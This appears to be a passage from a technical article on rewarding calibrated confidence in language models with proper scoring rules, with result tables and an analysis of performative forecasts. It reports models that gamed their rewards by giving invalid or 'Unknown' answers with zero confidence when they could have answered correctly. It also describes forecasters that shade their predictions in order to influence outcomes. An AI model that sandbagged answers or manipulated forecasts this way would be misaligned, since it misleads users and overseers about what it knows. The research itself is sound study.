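| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
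|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since asking the model trained only on correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model's error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

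The log-score model was slightly worse but still tried to answer hard questions. The log reward did stop the model from giving valid answers in a toy task that Damani and colleagues designed to be nearly unpredictable. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the log reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

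Tan and colleagues found the same behavior on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, and on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
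| Plus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 |
| Plus Brier score, doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus log score, about a fifth of the weight | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 40.6 |

The accuracy losses follow the theory closely. The doubled Brier score, whose break-even chance is 50%, reduced accuracy less than the log score did, and both reduced it proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. The losses vanished when the log score's weight was reduced to about a fifth, which lowers the break-even chance to 1.3%. When Tan and colleagues left all the paragraphs in place, the full log score lowered accuracy by only one point. This may explain why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse on HotpotQA, since their test also included both necessary paragraphs.

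A scoring rule with good incentives can still produce poor results. One rule gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. It never rewards a wrong answer, yet accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems fell to 22.6% with it. Tan and colleagues suggest studying how stable training is under different rewards.

It is debatable whether a model that gives up in this way is dishonest. Some of the responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is accurate as a rating of the response itself. But the model could often have answered correctly, so the rating misleads anyone who takes it as a sign of what the model knows.

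Wu and colleagues limited the confidence in their log score to a range just inside 0 and 1, which bounds the score. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the calibration error was 0.223 with a correctness reward (70.5% accuracy), 0.032 with the Brier reward (75.5%) and 0.075 with the limited log reward (70.1%). When the model could abstain, the log reward increased the ratio of right to wrong answers the most, which fits its extra weight on extreme targets. Wu and colleagues trained the Brier and log versions with different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the rule may not be the only cause of these differences.

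### When the answer is already fixed

The log score is safe if the reward can't affect the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies reinforcement learning only to the tokens in which the model states its confidence, after it has answered the question. The chance that the answer is right is already fixed, so the model can't raise its reward by answering badly, and any strictly proper rule makes honest confidence optimal.

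Damani and colleagues tested how much this separation matters, using a Brier reward with no points for correctness. When the reward covered the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. A bounded rule therefore does not prevent this if correctness earns nothing. When the reward covered only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

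A model can also learn to state its confidence through fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner*, a 2025 method, uses a version of the Brier score adapted to tokens that express confidence, such as "80%". The training data must mark each answer as right or wrong but need not include the correct confidence level. The method improved calibration on several reasoning tasks, and the better confidence estimates helped models correct their own mistakes.

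The form of the report can matter as well as the rule. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models with the reward 2pc − c², where c is the stated confidence and p is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With the same rule, asking for a decimal probability worked better than asking for a whole number. In one Qwen model, the calibration error became very low, but most stated confidences were also low, so the good calibration score hid a narrow range of reports. Later methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026) keep the reward of correctness minus a Brier penalty and also ask for confidence in the reasoning.

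### Scoring the probabilities behind an answer

A developer can also reward honest probabilities without asking the model to state them. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for models that choose from a list of options. The model samples option a, to which it gave probability pₐ, and earns 1 − pₐ if the option is right and −pₐ if it is wrong. Writing cₐ for 1 or 0 in these two cases, the average update in reinforcement learning is

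Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇ log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)²

The last expression is half the gradient that lowers the Brier loss. Subtracting the model's own probability, pₐ, makes the rule strictly proper. Without it, the update would increase Σₐ cₐpₐ, which rewards exaggeration. The rule suits single-token choices, but the probability of one wording of a long answer isn't the model's confidence in the answer's meaning.

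All of these rewards depend on the person or program that marks the answers. A model trained with RLCR learns to report the chance that the grader will mark its answer right, so if the answer key marks the goldfish myth as correct, the model does best by stating the myth with high confidence.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A model that can fail on purpose has some control over the event it forecasts. The usual theory assumes that forecasters have no such control. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy made this assumption explicitly in his 1956 paper.

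Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without this assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A forecast is honest here if it is still correct after people react to it.

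Suppose the chance of a run is 28% plus 0.3 times the forecast. The only honest forecast is 40%, since 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.4. But a forecaster who gives a lower number also makes a run less likely, and the outcome becomes easier to predict. To find the best forecast x, write f(x) for the resulting chance of a run and G for the bowl that defines the scoring rule. The expected score is the plane's height at f(x):

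G(x) + G′(x)(f(x) − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x − f(x) = f′(x) · G′(x)/G″(x)

The left side is the forecast's error, which is proportional to the forecaster's influence, f′(x), and to the ratio of the bowl's slope to its curvature. This ratio depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Best forecast | Actual chance of a run | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 33.4% | 38.0% | 4.6 |
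| Brier | 32.5% | 37.8% | 5.3 |
| Spherical | 30.2% | 37.0% | 6.9 |
| Exponential bowl, G(x) = e^(20x) | 42.1% | 40.6% | 1.5 |

The rule therefore changes the size of the error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, some strictly proper rules make the error as small as we like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. The exponential bowl keeps the error small because its slope is everywhere a twentieth of its curvature. Its serious drawback is that it would barely penalize ordinary errors on unlikely events, because its curvature near 100% is about 500 million times its curvature near 0%.

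Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can make their bound on the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two possible outcomes. They also show that, under mild assumptions, the best forecast is almost never honest, whichever smooth strictly proper rule the developer uses. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

Even an honest forecast can do harm. In one version of the bank example, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that the true probability. The expected Brier score, where higher is better, is 0.82 for both 10% and 90%, but only 0.52 for 60%. A forecaster choosing among the three by score would avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer a safe bank to a likely run. The log and spherical scores rank the three forecasts the same way.

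Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. Changing the training can also help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures, such as repeatedly retraining the model on the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts because each update treats the outcomes as fixed. Pretraining on existing text is similarly safe because the model's forecast can't change a document someone has already written. The risk of manipulation is greater if developers reward a deployed forecaster for its score on events that its own forecasts influenced.

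### What pretraining leaves for honest reports

Training a model to report its confidence is easier if the model already contains information about which of its answers are right. Calibrated base models seem to contain this information but don't automatically put it into words. When Damani and colleagues asked the Qwen base model in the RLCR experiment to state its confidence as a number, it was badly overconfident, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

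The probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens can be more informative than the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model scored 50% using its stated confidence but 72% using its answer-token probabilities. Those probabilities were far too high overall, but they ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, which scored 69%. In mathematics, the answer-token probabilities scored only 52%, compared with 67% for RLCR's stated confidence. After long reasoning, a model has usually settled on its answer before writing it, so the last few tokens reveal little doubt.

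Wu and colleagues found that training on mathematics also helped with factual questions. With the Brier reward, the same measure rose from 56% to 70% on SimpleQA, although the training had included no such questions and the model answered only 6% of them correctly. The improvement must draw largely on information the model already had. The model was still poorly calibrated, however, with its calibration error falling only from 0.82 to 0.46.

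An experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests another way to use this information. They asked four models each question twice and had a model abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models and raised the score at every stated penalty. It also reduced accuracy, so ordinary grading would discourage developers from using the method.

A model that answers only when two of its sampled answers agree would almost always abstain on an unfamiliar birthday if it spread its guesses evenly over the calendar, because the two would agree only one time in 365. If training on right-or-wrong rewards had taught it to give the same false date every time, the two answers would always agree and the model would give that date.

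These methods work on models almost certainly pretrained with log loss, and nobody seems to have tried them on a model pretrained with the Brier or spherical score. Such a model's probabilities might be a less reliable guide to which rare facts it has learned, because those scores barely penalize errors on small probabilities.
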